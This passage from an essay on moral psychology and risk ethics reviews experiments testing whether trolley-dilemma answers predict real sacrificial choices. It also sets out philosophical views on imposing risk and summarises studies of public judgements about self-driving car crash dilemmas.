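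The old questionnaire also provided little information for a prediction. The paper lists six scenarios, but only one, with two people on the main track and one on the side track, involves sacrificing fewer people to save more. The scenario with five people on one track and none on the other appears twice, and one of these entries may be a misprint for the classic choice between five and one. If so, the prediction about sacrificial choices would still depend on only two answers, given several years earlier. These few old answers nevertheless had some predictive power, which suggests that part of what they measured was lasting.

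That lasting part may have little to do with sacrifice, because in half of the 12 unequal scenarios the player only had to avoid destroying money for nothing. Participants who did better on the puzzles were more likely to make utilitarian choices in the game, by about 3 points for each extra correct answer out of six. Dickinson suggests that careful thinking may link immoral choices in the two settings. It explains the utilitarian choices less convincingly, because people who did better on the puzzles had been less likely to count as utilitarian in the earlier hypothetical cases.

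In effect, the game's stakes were even lower than a dollar, because an answer counted only if the computer drew that scenario and made that participant the decision-maker. With five bags on one track and one on the other, the group had seven members, so any one participant's answer had roughly a 1 in 100 chance of counting at best.

### Real patients and a redirected donation

In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) gave people a real choice about lives. They worked with a charity that treats tuberculosis in India, where €380 pays for the treatment of five patients and saves one life on average. Participants learned that a €380 donation would go to patients in one Indian state unless they redirected it to another. Redirecting it would triple the donation and save three lives on average, but the one life in the first state would be lost.

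The choice was hypothetical in half of the design. In the other half, each decision had a 10 per cent chance of taking effect, and the researchers eventually carried out 23. Among the 548 people in the final sample, 21 per cent refused to redirect the hypothetical donation and 24 per cent refused to redirect the real one. This 3-point difference was not significant, and the true difference is probably between about −4 and 10 percentage points.

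As a group, participants did roughly what they had said they would do. When the researchers used the same charity but let participants choose between the donation and money for themselves, real consequences changed the answers drastically. Together with the results on shocks for cash, this suggests that hypothetical answers are least reliable when respondents have something to gain. However, self-interest can't be the only cause of gaps between hypothetical and real choices, because they also appeared in the mouse and meals experiments, where participants had nothing to gain.

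The tuberculosis choice also differs from a trolley problem because a participant who redirects the donation fails to save someone, whereas a bystander who throws the switch kills someone. In Foot's terms, the participant faces two duties to help, and it is usually fine to help the larger number. Many people who object to killing one person to save five would not object to redirecting the money. The study is therefore better evidence about how people allocate help than about whether they would inflict harm.

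Bénabou and colleagues also tested whether the tuberculosis choice predicted behaviour in five other tasks where a good result required a questionable act. For example, participants could trigger a €15 donation to children with cancer by lying to someone, at a small cost to that person. They could secure a larger donation by giving in to another participant's demand for a bribe, or trigger a donation by anonymously declaring support for the destruction of the environment. Refusing to redirect the tuberculosis money correlated at 0.16 with refusing to lie, and at only 0.03 to 0.06 with refusals in the other four tasks.

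Most people gave mixed responses. Only about 10 per cent refused in at least four of the six situations, and another 10 per cent never refused. Each task may have measured its own moral concern quite well, since someone can reasonably care more about honesty than about bribes. If so, people have no single willingness to accept bad means for good ends that one trolley answer could reveal.

### The studies side by side

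These studies report their results in different units, but two of them are easier to compare if we divide a regression's test statistic by the square root of the sample size, which gives a rough correlation. For the real mice, the correlation is 0.83 divided by √192, or about 0.06. For Dickinson's results, it is about 0.16 for all 12 unequal scenarios and 0.09 for the sacrificial ones.

| Study | Victim | What the victim could lose | Delay between answers and real choice | Real against hypothetical choices | Strength of prediction |
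|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FeldmanHall and colleagues | A stranger | Freedom from up to 20 painful shocks | None; different people | Kept £12.52 against £1.53 | Not tested |
| Bostyn and colleagues, mice | One mouse | Freedom from a painful shock, which was fake | 1–2 weeks | 84% against 66% pressed | About 0.06 (−0.08 to 0.20) |
| *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* | One volunteer or two | Freedom from a painful shock | 2 weeks | No figure in the abstract | "Moderate" or "very modest" |
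| Dickinson and Masclet | Another student | Part of their earnings | Same session | Different tasks | None for utilitarian answers; a positive link for immoral ones |
| Dickinson | Other participants | $1 each | 4–5 years | Different stakes | About 0.16 overall (0.05 to 0.27); 0.09 if sacrificial (−0.02 to 0.21) |
| Bénabou and colleagues | Tuberculosis patients | A life, on average | None; different people | 76% against 79% redirected | 0.03 to 0.16 with other tasks |

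The prediction figures available in the table are low, but perhaps not mainly because the choices were real. Among the students who only read about the mice, the same rough conversion gives a correlation of about 0.23 between their dilemma answers and their hypothetical choice. This link was weak even though both answers were hypothetical and came from the same sitting. Changing the victims from people to mice and relying on a single yes-or-no choice probably weakened the prediction, even without real shocks.

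Low stakes make this problem worse. The hypothetical dilemmas are mostly about death, while the real choices are mostly about brief pain or small sums. Someone who refuses to kill one person to save five may be willing to destroy one dollar to save five, because a rule against killing hardly applies to bonuses. Their answers would differ even if they predicted their own behaviour perfectly in both cases. To find out how much it matters that a choice is real, researchers need to compare hypothetical and real choices with the same stakes, as the mouse and tuberculosis experiments did with separate groups.

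Small losses also can't show how serious a harm people would inflict to prevent a greater one. Even if 87 per cent of participants will sacrifice one bonus to save three or five, a similar share might not sacrifice a finger or a life. Some may think any harm is worth inflicting if it prevents a greater one, while others may think a dollar is too little to have scruples about and would refuse once the harm became serious. Both groups make the same choice in the Payoff-Trolley game, but an agency deciding on a hazard that could kill people would need to tell them apart.

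## Accepting a certain sacrifice and accepting a risk

Larger stakes alone would not make these experiments resemble an agency's decision, because the participants knew exactly who would lose what. An agency that licenses a hazardous technology doesn't know whom it will kill, or whether it will kill anyone. It is therefore unclear whether someone who accepts a certain sacrifice must also accept a risk. A short argument concludes that she must:

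1. A risk is a chance of harm.
2. A chance of harm matters in proportion to its probability, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of a death is a thousandth as bad as a death.
3. So whoever accepts one death to prevent five should accept any risk with the same ratio of expected deaths.

The expected number of deaths is the number of people who might die multiplied by the probability that they will. By this argument, Anna, who would divert the trolley, should also accept a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 people if that would save five. Philosophers dispute both premises, and the conclusion also depends on there being no other difference between the two cases.

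### Three ways to expect one death

Suppose an act would save five people who will otherwise die, but would harm or endanger others in one of three ways. In the first case, it kills one named person. In the second, it gives each of 1,000 people an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so there is about a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) that at least one of them dies. In the third, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 1,000 people together and otherwise harms nobody.

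| | Named victim | Separate risks | Shared disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest risk to any one person | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that anyone dies | 100% | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that two or more people die | 0% | 26% | 0.1% |

Moral theories differ on these cases largely because they depend on different rows of the table. Someone who judges by expected deaths uses only the first row and considers the cases equivalent.

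Contractualists hold that an act is right if it follows principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Ex ante contractualists consider each person's prospects before anyone knows how things will turn out, so they look at the second row. The named victim has a much stronger objection than anyone who faces a 1 in 1,000 risk. Killing him is therefore harder to justify than the other two cases, which rank equally.

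Ex post contractualists consider how people will end up. Someone who dies has lost everything, however unlikely her death was. One version of this view discounts her objection by the chance that anyone will die, as shown in the third row. The shared disaster is then the easiest to justify, even though it could kill 1,000 people, because contractualists typically don't add up different people's objections. Without the discount, all three cases are equally objectionable, because someone can die in each.

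People who believe in a right not to be killed have to decide how much risk infringes it. The table uses a limit of 1 per cent as an example.

| View | Ranking or verdict |
|---|---|
| Expected deaths | All three tie |
| Ex ante contractualism | Named victim worst; the other two tie |
| Ex post contractualism, with the discount | Named victim worst, then separate risks, then shared disaster |
| An absolute right against any risk | All three forbidden |
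| A right with a 1% limit on the risk to each person | Only the named victim forbidden |
| A right with a 1% limit on the chance of killing anyone | Named victim and separate risks forbidden |

On all of these views, imposing the separate risks is at least as easy to justify as killing the named victim. So even people who reject the second premise have some reason to accept part of the conclusion, that anyone who accepts the certain sacrifice should accept the same expected harm spread over many people. Accepting the risks does not commit someone to accepting the sacrifice, since several views allow the separate risks and forbid the killing.

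### Before the event or after it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains why contractualists find it hard to choose between the two perspectives. Reasonable people accept small risks of death for minor benefits, for example by cycling to the shop to save half an hour. They could therefore accept a rule that lets everyone drive on residential streets. But if everyone follows that rule, a few people will almost certainly die so that many others can save time, and that is hard to justify to those few.

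In *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012), James describes a basic dilemma for contractualists. If they consider actual outcomes, they can hardly justify the risks that most public policy creates. If they consider only expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from adding up costs and benefits, which they had hoped to avoid. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the ex post view, which considers actual outcomes, as viable but acknowledges that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities.

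Suppose we draw lots among 1,000 people and kill the loser to save five others. Before the draw, each person faces a 1 in 1,000 risk, just as in the case of separate risks, so an ex ante contractualist seems to have no stronger objection to the lottery. But one person is certain to die, and after the draw we would be killing an identified person. A defender of the ex ante view can reply that we must be able to justify each step when we take it, including the killing, and that the separate risks involve no later step at which anyone has to kill an identified person. This reply lets the ex ante view treat the two cases differently, but the difference then depends largely on whether the harm requires a second decision.

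Accidents raise another difficulty. Most of us think the victim of a risky but permissible activity should receive compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why, since they judge the activity by people's prospects before anyone was hurt.

### Can a risk wrong someone it never harms?

The first premise treats a risk as only a chance of harm. But many people would say that a drunk driver who speeds past a school and hits nobody still wrongs the children by treating their lives as unimportant. If so, his drive is not morally equivalent to a safe one, even though neither hurts anyone.

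This is a problem for expected-value reasoning, which assumes that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on how likely it was or on what else might have happened. Counting the disrespect as a further harm would mean giving up that assumption, because the amount of disrespect depends on the probabilities. Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, also argues that appraising a risky act as a mixture of possible outcomes does not solve the moral problem. He starts instead from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, which holds unless something outweighs it.

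The drunk driver had no good reason to endanger anyone, though, whereas taking the risks in the three cases saves five lives. A defender of the first premise can say that a risk shows disrespect only when nothing justifies it. I find that reply persuasive for the driver's recklessness, but if exposing people to risk wrongs them even slightly, the separate risks wrong 1,000 people, while the killing wrongs one. Someone who thinks these small wrongs add up could accept the killing and refuse the separate risks without contradicting herself.

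### Where to draw the line for small risks

The second premise conflicts with how most people think about rules against harm. You may drive a friend to the airport, even though you might kill a pedestrian on the way, and you don't have to show that the trip saves enough lives to outweigh that risk. *Risk Ethics* cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who asked how small a risk of harm has to be before imposing it stops violating someone's rights. If no risk is small enough, almost every ordinary activity is impermissible. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

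The natural alternative is a threshold, such as a rule that an act may carry at most a 0.1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person. Any number looks arbitrary, and a threshold gives odd results when risks combine. In an example from Jackson and Smith (2006), recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. You may shoot a murderer but not someone who endangers others innocently, and you aren't sure which each skier is.

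Suppose your limit is a 10 per cent risk of shooting an innocent person, and each of two skiers has an independent 8 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.92², or about 15 per cent, so you may not shoot both. If you reply that each shot is a separate act, you will have to say that you may kill both with two bullets but not with one.

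Aboodi, Borer and Enoch propose applying the limit to each potential victim instead. Each skier then faces a risk below 10 per cent, and you may shoot both. Critics including Huemer reply that the problem returns when one person faces many risks. Under a limit of 0.1 per cent for each act, you could expose your neighbour to a 0.05 per cent risk of death every day, and he would have about a 17 per cent chance of dying within a year. You could also expose a million people to a risk of 0.09 per cent, which would kill about 900 of them, but you could not expose a single person to a risk of 0.11 per cent.

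A more flexible approach keeps expected values but limits how much good consequences can count. In the encyclopedia's example, saving lives adds at most 100 points, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. Killing someone for certain is then never permissible, but a risk of up to 10 per cent of doing so may be, if enough lives can be saved.

Although this approach is built to tolerate small risks, it can rule out a public policy that spreads a small risk over many people. If every killing carries a penalty of 1,000 points, the separate risks and the shared disaster both have an expected penalty of 1,000, so no number of lives saved could justify them. If breaking the rule carries a penalty of 1,000 points however many people die, the expected penalty is 632 points for the separate risks, which remain forbidden, and 1 point for the shared disaster, which is easy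 to justify.

Proportionality also leaves out what the people at risk would prefer. Suppose a government can either cut air pollution, adding about six months to everyone's life, or prevent fatal road accidents, adding three months to the average life. People who particularly dread a sudden early death might choose safer roads. Buchak argues that a decision-maker should weigh the effects on each person according to that person's own attitude to risk, whereas Bovens thinks it reasonable to be more cautious on someone else's behalf than that person would be.

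### What else separates the cases

Even if both premises were true, the trolley case and a real hazard would differ in other ways that could matter, such as consent. A mountaineer may accept a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for herself, but that doesn't entitle her to impose it on a stranger. *Risk Ethics* points out that utilitarians make no moral distinction between accepting a risk for oneself and imposing it on someone else.

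It also matters who benefits. If the five people saved come from the same 1,000 who face the separate risks, each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying because of the act and a 5 in 1,000 chance of living because of it, so everyone has reason to welcome it in advance. If the five are outsiders, the 1,000 bear the risk and get nothing. Hansson regards a risk to someone as acceptable only if it is part of a fair system of sharing risks that benefits her. Anna may therefore approve a technology that endangers its own users, but refuse one with the same expected deaths that endangers only the neighbours of a factory. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, adds that people who create risks have rights too, since banning every hazard would leave nobody free to act.

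The man on the track is an identified victim, but nobody knows beforehand whom a technology will kill. Ex ante contractualists can treat this difference as morally relevant when it reflects a difference in risk, but that is harder to defend if the only difference is that we know the victim's name or have seen a photograph. Concern for those at greatest risk can also conflict with saving the most lives, because a small reduction in risk for a whole population may prevent more deaths than a large reduction for a few people. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, thinks ex ante contractualism handles many such conflicts well, but perhaps not all.

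Pushing someone off a footbridge cannot be undone, but an agency can often withdraw a licence after the first injuries. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm if the damage could exceed what anyone could realistically repair. It could then be right to accept one technology and reject another with the same expected harm, because only the first leaves time to correct a mistake.

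Finally, real probabilities are estimates. Suppose regulators think there is a 90 per cent chance that a technology is harmless and a 10 per cent chance that it gives each of 1,000 people a 1 in 100 risk of death. Each person's overall risk is still 1 in 1,000, and the expected number of deaths is still one. But the chance that anyone dies falls from 63 to about 10 per cent, and if the technology is dangerous, it will kill about ten people. When everyone faces the same uncertain probability, their separate risks become more like a shared disaster, so someone who fears disasters has reason to treat well-understood and poorly understood hazards differently.

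### People don't believe the trolley will stop

People who answer a dilemma often don't treat the harm and the rescue as certain, although the short argument presents them that way. In seven studies with 968 participants, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, in *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018), found that people replaced the stated outcomes with their own estimates, even when told explicitly what would happen, and that these estimates influenced their moral judgements.

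Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, measured such beliefs directly. Participants read that they could save five people either by steering a truck into a bystander or by pushing someone off a cliff to satisfy a gangster. In the second experiment, 401 participants read that the five would survive if they sacrificed the one. The published regression implies that, on average, they put the chance of the five surviving at about 74 per cent in the truck case and only 40 per cent in the gangster case. The lower estimate seems sensible, since a gangster may not keep his word.

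Participants' estimates were much the same when they gave them before choosing, and when the researchers added a third option that saved everyone. This suggests that participants were not adjusting their estimates to justify their choices.

In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) asked 84 people about 18 common dilemmas. The participants' average estimates for the two trolley cases let us test whether doubt alone could justify refusing.

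| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| The five survive if you act | 84% | 69% |
| The one dies if you act | 80% | 86% |
| The five die if you don't act | 77% | 75% |
| The one survives if you don't act | 78% | 87% |
| Chose to sacrifice the one | 55% | 24% |

If the act is certain to kill one person and save the five, it saves a net 5q − 1 lives on average, where q is the chance that the five would otherwise die. This is negative when q is below 0.2, so someone who counts only lives should refuse if she thinks the five have a more than 80 per cent chance of surviving anyway.

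When the rescue and the death are also uncertain, the expected net number of lives saved is five times the reduction in each of the five people's chance of dying, minus the increase in the one person's chance. Using the unrounded averages, this is 5 × (0.745 − 0.315) − (0.864 − 0.132), or about 1.4 lives, for the footbridge and about 2.4 for the switch. Both are well below the net four lives saved in the story but still above zero.

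Doubt therefore weakens the case for acting, especially on the footbridge, but the average participant still expected the sacrifice to save lives. Shou and Song found the same for individuals. Almost everyone's estimates, including those of people who refused, implied that killing the one would save more lives. Most people who refused must have had some other reason, such as a rule against killing.

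The wording affects how much people doubt the stated outcome. Shou and colleagues gave 272 other participants either the usual "will" or an explicit "100%". In all seven dilemmas for which they list results, "100%" raised support for the sacrifice by between 4 and 14 percentage points. Support for pushing the man off the footbridge rose from 36 to 43 per cent. A survey that compares a trolley question worded with "will" to a policy question with stated odds therefore compares two uncertain cases, and the researcher knows the probabilities in only one.

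### Putting the odds into the question

In *Ethics Under Uncertainty* (2014), Kortenkamp and Moore had 140 students judge dilemmas whose outcomes either "will" or "might" happen. The students rated killing one person to save many as less appropriate and less moral when the outcomes were uncertain. A follow-up experiment found that neither the change in expected value nor a wish to avoid the worst case fully explained this. Because the "might" versions made both the harm and the rescue uncertain, the result doesn't show which uncertainty lowered the ratings.

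In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) separated accepting a certain sacrifice from accepting a risk. Participants read about a missile heading for a house. Bob could destroy it with a rocket, but the explosion might kill people in a field below. In one experiment, with 616 people, the rescue was certain and the chance of deaths in the field varied. For example, some participants read that Bob would certainly kill one person, and others that he had a 1 per cent chance of killing 100. In another, with 603 people, the deaths in the field were certain and the chance of the missile hitting the house varied. As that chance fell, the number of people in the house rose to keep the expected deaths the same.

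The table gives the share who thought Bob should fire, averaged over three ratios of lives saved to lives lost.

| Stated probability | Deaths in the field uncertain | Threat to the house uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 84% |
| 50% | 78% | 68% |
| 20% | 80% | 66% |
| 10% | 74% | 60% |
| 1% | 83% | 40% |

In the first experiment, participants' judgments as a group were consistent with the short argument. Changing the probability of harm made no reliable difference when the expected deaths stayed the same, although support rose when the rocket saved more lives for each one lost. One of the risks was a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 people, a smaller version of the shared disaster, so there was also no sign of a special fear of catastrophe. The ratio of lives saved to lives lost mattered more than the net number saved. In related experiments, people were about as willing to kill 100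 to save 200 as to kill one to save two, but much less willing to kill 99 to save 100.

In the second experiment, by contrast, support halved when the missile had only a 1 per cent chance of hitting a house with many more people in it. Participants wanted to be sure of the benefit before accepting a killing that was certain. An agency should therefore expect more resistance to a technology whose harms are certain and benefits speculative than to one whose harms are speculative and benefits certain, even if the expected numbers are the same.

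These results concern only level consistency, because each participant judged only one version. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo found that people vary widely in whether they would rather try to save more people with a lower chance of success or fewer people with a higher chance.

Support was also not proportional to the added harm when people were already in danger. In Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2021), *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas*, participants considered saving two people by raising four bystanders' risk of death by 25 percentage points. This adds one expected death wherever the risk starts. On a scale from −5 to 5, support averaged 1.55 when the risk rose from 0 to 25 per cent and −0.55 when it rose from 75 to 100. In a second experiment, with 329 people, support depended on the final risk but not reliably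 on the size of the increase, even among those who remembered both numbers correctly.

This pattern is hard to defend on any of the views in the earlier table. Raising each bystander's risk from 50 to 100 per cent adds twice as much risk as raising it from 75 to 100. A regulator makes the same mistake by judging a new hazard on people's total risk and ignoring how much of that risk the hazard added.

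### Judging the gamble by its result

Fleischhut, Meder and Gigerenzer, in *Moral Hindsight* (2017), gave each of 671 people one of six realistic decisions, such as whether a government should grow genetically modified maize to prevent a famine although it might cause allergies and damage ecosystems. Some participants didn't know whether the side effects would occur, some read that they had occurred, and the rest read that they had not.

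Of the people who didn't know the outcome, 31 per cent judged the decision morally impermissible, compared with 43 per cent of those who read that harm had followed and 19 per cent of those who read that it hadn't. The researchers told the last two groups to ignore the outcome when estimating how likely the side effects had been, but those groups' estimates averaged 61 and 29 per cent respectively, compared with 46 per cent in the first group.

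Only the 274 participants who gave a trade-off between costs and benefits as their main reason changed their moral judgements in this way. The others adjusted their probability estimates but not their verdicts. This fits the idea that people who weigh consequences use the probabilities they believe in, although participants might also have adjusted the probabilities to suit their verdicts. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczen, 2022) reports ten later experiments with 2,043 people, in which a harmful outcome likewise made the harm seem more probable in retrospect and the person responsible seem more negligent.

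Ex post contractualism doesn't justify calling a gamble reckless just because it turned out badly. Before a policy is adopted, supporters of this view consider the deaths it will foreseeably cause. Still, public acceptance of a risk before an accident is a poor guide to what people will say afterward.

### Which answers conflict

A person can consistently refuse to kill the named victim but accept the separate risks. She may think that people have a stronger objection to certain death than to a small risk, or that rights protect people only against larger risks. She would contradict herself if she also believed that only expected deaths matter.

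The opposite pair, accepting the killing but refusing the separate risks, is harder to defend when consent, benefits and everything else are equal. A person would need an unusual reason, such as believing that small wrongs to 1,000 people are together worse than one killing. Accepting the killing but refusing the risk of a shared disaster is easier to explain, since a person may think that losing 1,000 people at once is more than 1,000 times as bad as losing one.

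Someone who would divert a trolley but rejects a new technology may be responding to any of the other differences, or may not believe the promised benefits. If the technology is certain to kill one person, and she thinks there is only a 15 per cent chance that the five people it is meant to save would die without it, she expects it to save 0.75 lives on average. Counting lives then requires her to reject it.

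Other pairs of judgments are inconsistent under any moral theory. One is approving of shooting two skiers with two bullets but condemning shooting them with one bullet, when the risks and reasons are the same. Another is calling a decision permissible beforehand and impermissible afterwards, when the only new fact is bad luck.

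## Judgements about risk in driving and pandemics

People who answer a question about a missile or a gangster know little about either beyond what the story tells them, but they know much more about traffic and infectious disease. They can use that knowledge to judge a contextualised risk, which is a risk described in a recognisable real setting, with its probabilities, institutions and affected people.

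Researchers have brought dilemmas closer to real hazards in three ways. Some keep the certain deaths but set the dilemma in a hospital or on a road. Some replace certain death with a stated risk. Others ask whether people would buy a product or support a law.

### Oxygen and antibiotics

In *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, Robin Carron and colleagues tested whether a realistic setting makes people more willing to sacrifice someone. In January 2021, 140 French participants imagined that they ran a hospital department and could save five new patients only by taking a vital supply from a patient in critical condition, who would then die. Half read that a new coronavirus had caused a shortage of oxygen, and the other half that bacteria in the city's water had caused a shortage of antibiotics.

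Participants found the coronavirus version clearly more realistic, rating the likelihood that it depicted something that had really happened at 5.44 out of 6 on average, compared with 4.37 for the other version. But the two groups did not differ reliably in their moral answers, and people who found their version more realistic were no more willing to sacrifice the patient. Belief that the sacrifice would work was slightly more closely related to their answers, correlating at 0.22 with willingness to take the supply and at 0.18 with judging this appropriate.

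The second experiment, with 320 students, therefore varied both the setting and how well the sacrifice would work. In some versions, taking the supply was certain to save the five, who would not survive a transfer, and fetching more from another hospital would take too long. In the others, the rescue was uncertain and participants could imagine better solutions. The Covid-19 setting again made no reliable difference. Students were more willing to take the supply when success was certain and the alternatives were ruled out, but they were no more inclined to call doing so appropriate.

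The assurances both removed doubts about the rescue and ruled out alternatives, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. They also only partly convinced people. Students who read them rated the rescue's chance of success at 4.87 out of 6, but the claim that no better option existed at only 3.12. A realistic hospital setting may make that claim even harder to believe, since readers know that real hospitals have other options.

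The lack of a Covid-19 effect is a narrow finding, because both versions were about scarce medical supplies and participants read both during the pandemic. In an experiment by Kneer and Hannikainen, described by Carron and colleagues, participants were more willing to disconnect one Covid-19 patient's oxygen to save five others than to order firefighters to abandon one person in a burning house to save five in another. Watkins and Laham found that people considered killing one person to save five more acceptable in war than in peace. A setting may therefore affect people's answers when it has its own rules, such as those of triage or war, but naming a real disease doesn't seem to be enough to do so.

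Participants in Carron's experiments did not say what they thought of lockdowns or vaccines, so the results can't show whether someone who would take the oxygen would also support a pandemic measure that harms some people to protect others.

### What changes a vehicle expert's mind

Driving dilemmas also place moral choices in a familiar setting. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber et al., 2017), participants drove a virtual car and had to choose between two lanes with different obstacles. They generally spared as many virtual people as they could. Other features, such as a pavement or the need to sacrifice themselves, had limited influence on their choices.

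Interviews reveal more about people's reasons. For *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts who design, deploy or regulate self-driving cars or work on related technology. The experts considered two dilemmas. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of a car, and the car can either hit the boulder and kill the occupant or swerve onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian. After each expert answered, the interviewer changed details, for example by adding people, changing someone's age or placing a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

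| Response to the changed details | Experts |
|---|---|
| Changed their answer in both cases | 8 |
| Changed it only in the pedestrian case | 6 |
| Changed it only in the boulder case | 2 |
| Wavered without committing to a new answer | 11 |
| Kept their answer in both cases | 13 |
| Avoided the question | 6 |

Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives at stake, either to explain a change of mind or to defend their first answer. Their reason was not always that more lives count for more. One argued that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so a car should give the group more space. In a survey, this answer would count as utilitarian, although the reason for it is about engineering.

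Ten experts thought it most important that everyone obey the rules of the road. When they learned that one pedestrian was on the wrong side, some decided that the car should hit that person. One worried that if programmers let a car break rules in an emergency, they would soon need an endless list of exceptions. Another rejected the idea of a wrong side because it takes public space from people on foot.

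In the boulder case, eight experts said the car should not swerve, no matter how many passengers the interviewer added. They argued that the occupant "has decided to take the risk of traveling", whereas the pedestrian has not. One applied this even to children, because their parents had accepted the risk for them, which is a very broad idea of consent. Five experts cared whether the potential victims were good people, and three insisted that a car must protect its occupants regardless of how many people were at risk.

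The interviewers adapted their follow-up questions to each expert, so we can't tell from these counts which detail matters most. Most of the experts were from Western countries. But their reasons include two differences between trolley cases and real hazards, namely who agreed to the risk and who created the danger. The usual trolley case doesn't test either one, because the workmen on both tracks are doing their jobs. Two people who would both throw the switch may therefore disagree about the boulder.

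Popular answers to moral dilemmas don't automatically become policy. Milford and colleagues note that Germany's official guideline on automated driving rejects sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims in a crash.

### The same choice with smaller odds

All these cases involve certain death, but a car's software usually works with probabilities. *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (Krügel and Uhl, 2022) tested how much this difference matters. Krügel's dissertation, *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (2024), summarises the three studies, in which 1,011 Americans each judged one dilemma.

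In the ordinary switch case, 92 per cent favoured diverting the trolley towards the one person. When the five had a 1 per cent chance of getting out of the way, 91 per cent still favoured diverting it. Support fell gradually as the chance of escape rose to 20, 50 and then 80 per cent, reaching 49 per cent when the chance was 80 per cent.

Krügel points out that even then no clear majority favoured leaving the trolley on course. A 20 per cent chance of killing five people means one expected death, the same as killing one person for certain. Someone who counts only expected deaths has no reason to prefer either option, so we might expect a roughly even split.

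The researchers then replaced the trolley with an empty self-driving car that would endanger either one road worker or a group of five. The chance of an accident with the one was always 1 per cent, while the chance of an accident with the five was 1, 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 per cent. When the chances were equal, 90 per cent of participants thought the one should bear the risk. Support fell as the risk to the five fell, in almost the same way as in the trolley cases, although every probability was a hundred times smaller.

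This is good evidence of level consistency between certain deaths and small risks when the numbers and roles stay the same. Each person judged only one case, so it is not evidence of rank-order consistency.

The gradual decline in support also suggests that not everyone was counting expected deaths. When the five each face a 0.5 per cent risk and the one faces 1 per cent, endangering the five causes 2.5 times as many expected deaths, but the lone road worker faces twice the risk that any of the others would. An ex ante contractualist, who looks at the strongest individual objection, would spare him, and some participants may have reasoned similarly.

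### When nobody knows the odds

The risks of a new technology are hard to state precisely. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?* (2019), Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues compared risk, where people know the probabilities, with uncertainty, where they don't. In two experiments, 1,638 people considered scenarios in which a self-driving car had to stay in its lane or swerve, and either action might hit another road user.

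Preferences and moral judgements varied considerably with the probabilities when participants knew them, but less when some were unknown. Participants seemed to treat staying in the lane and making an emergency stop as a reasonable default, even when swerving would have led to less expected harm.

A preference for this default differs from the general preference for inaction in the CNI model, although the two could look alike. Braking hard is an action, and other road users expect it. Someone who favours it may be following a traffic rule or choosing the most predictable manoeuvre. Likewise, a survey about an unfamiliar hazard may measure what people consider normal to do more than how much harm they would accept.

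The default of staying in the lane also protected the car from criticism after an accident. In the second experiment, participants learned that the car had hit someone. The bad outcome, and hindsight about how likely it had been, affected their judgements of staying in the lane less than their judgements of swerving. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to program its cars to stay in the lane even where swerving would be safer on average.

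### A car for other people to buy

Approving of a car's behaviour is different from wanting to own the car. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked about both in six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 participants thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 per cent approved of the sacrifice when it would save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number saved.

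In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding in a car with someone else, in some cases a relative. Even with a relative aboard, they rated the morality of sacrificing the passengers to minimise casualties above the midpoint of the scale. But when they estimated how likely they were to buy a car that would sacrifice them and their relative in this way, the median answer was 19 out of 100. The median was 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians.

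Another survey suggests that people approve of such cars for others but are less willing to buy one. Participants divided 100 points between ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but 33 as a car to buy themselves.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each person is safest if her own car protects her and everyone else's cars protect pedestrians. They compare it to the case of parents who oppose compulsory vaccination because they want to minimise what they see as a risk to their own child, even though this raises the risk to others.

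Governments often solve such problems by making everyone follow the same rule, but participants disliked that too. Their agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 if it was unregulated and 21 if the law required it to minimise casualties.

The researchers conclude that such a law could increase deaths by delaying a safer technology. Suppose that self-driving cars would prevent 900 road deaths a year in some country, and that programming them to sacrifice passengers would prevent another ten. If the law delays the cars by a year, it will take 90 years to make up for the 900 deaths.

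This argument depends on how well people predict what they will buy. The participants were online workers who earned 25 cents each and had never seen such a car for sale. They answered after imagining a crash in which the car would kill them, and in some cases a relative too. A real buyer would weigh the minute chance of that crash against price, convenience and overall safety. The figures are good evidence that people approve of the sacrifice more than they want to buy a car programmed to make it, but weak evidence of how many such cars would sell.

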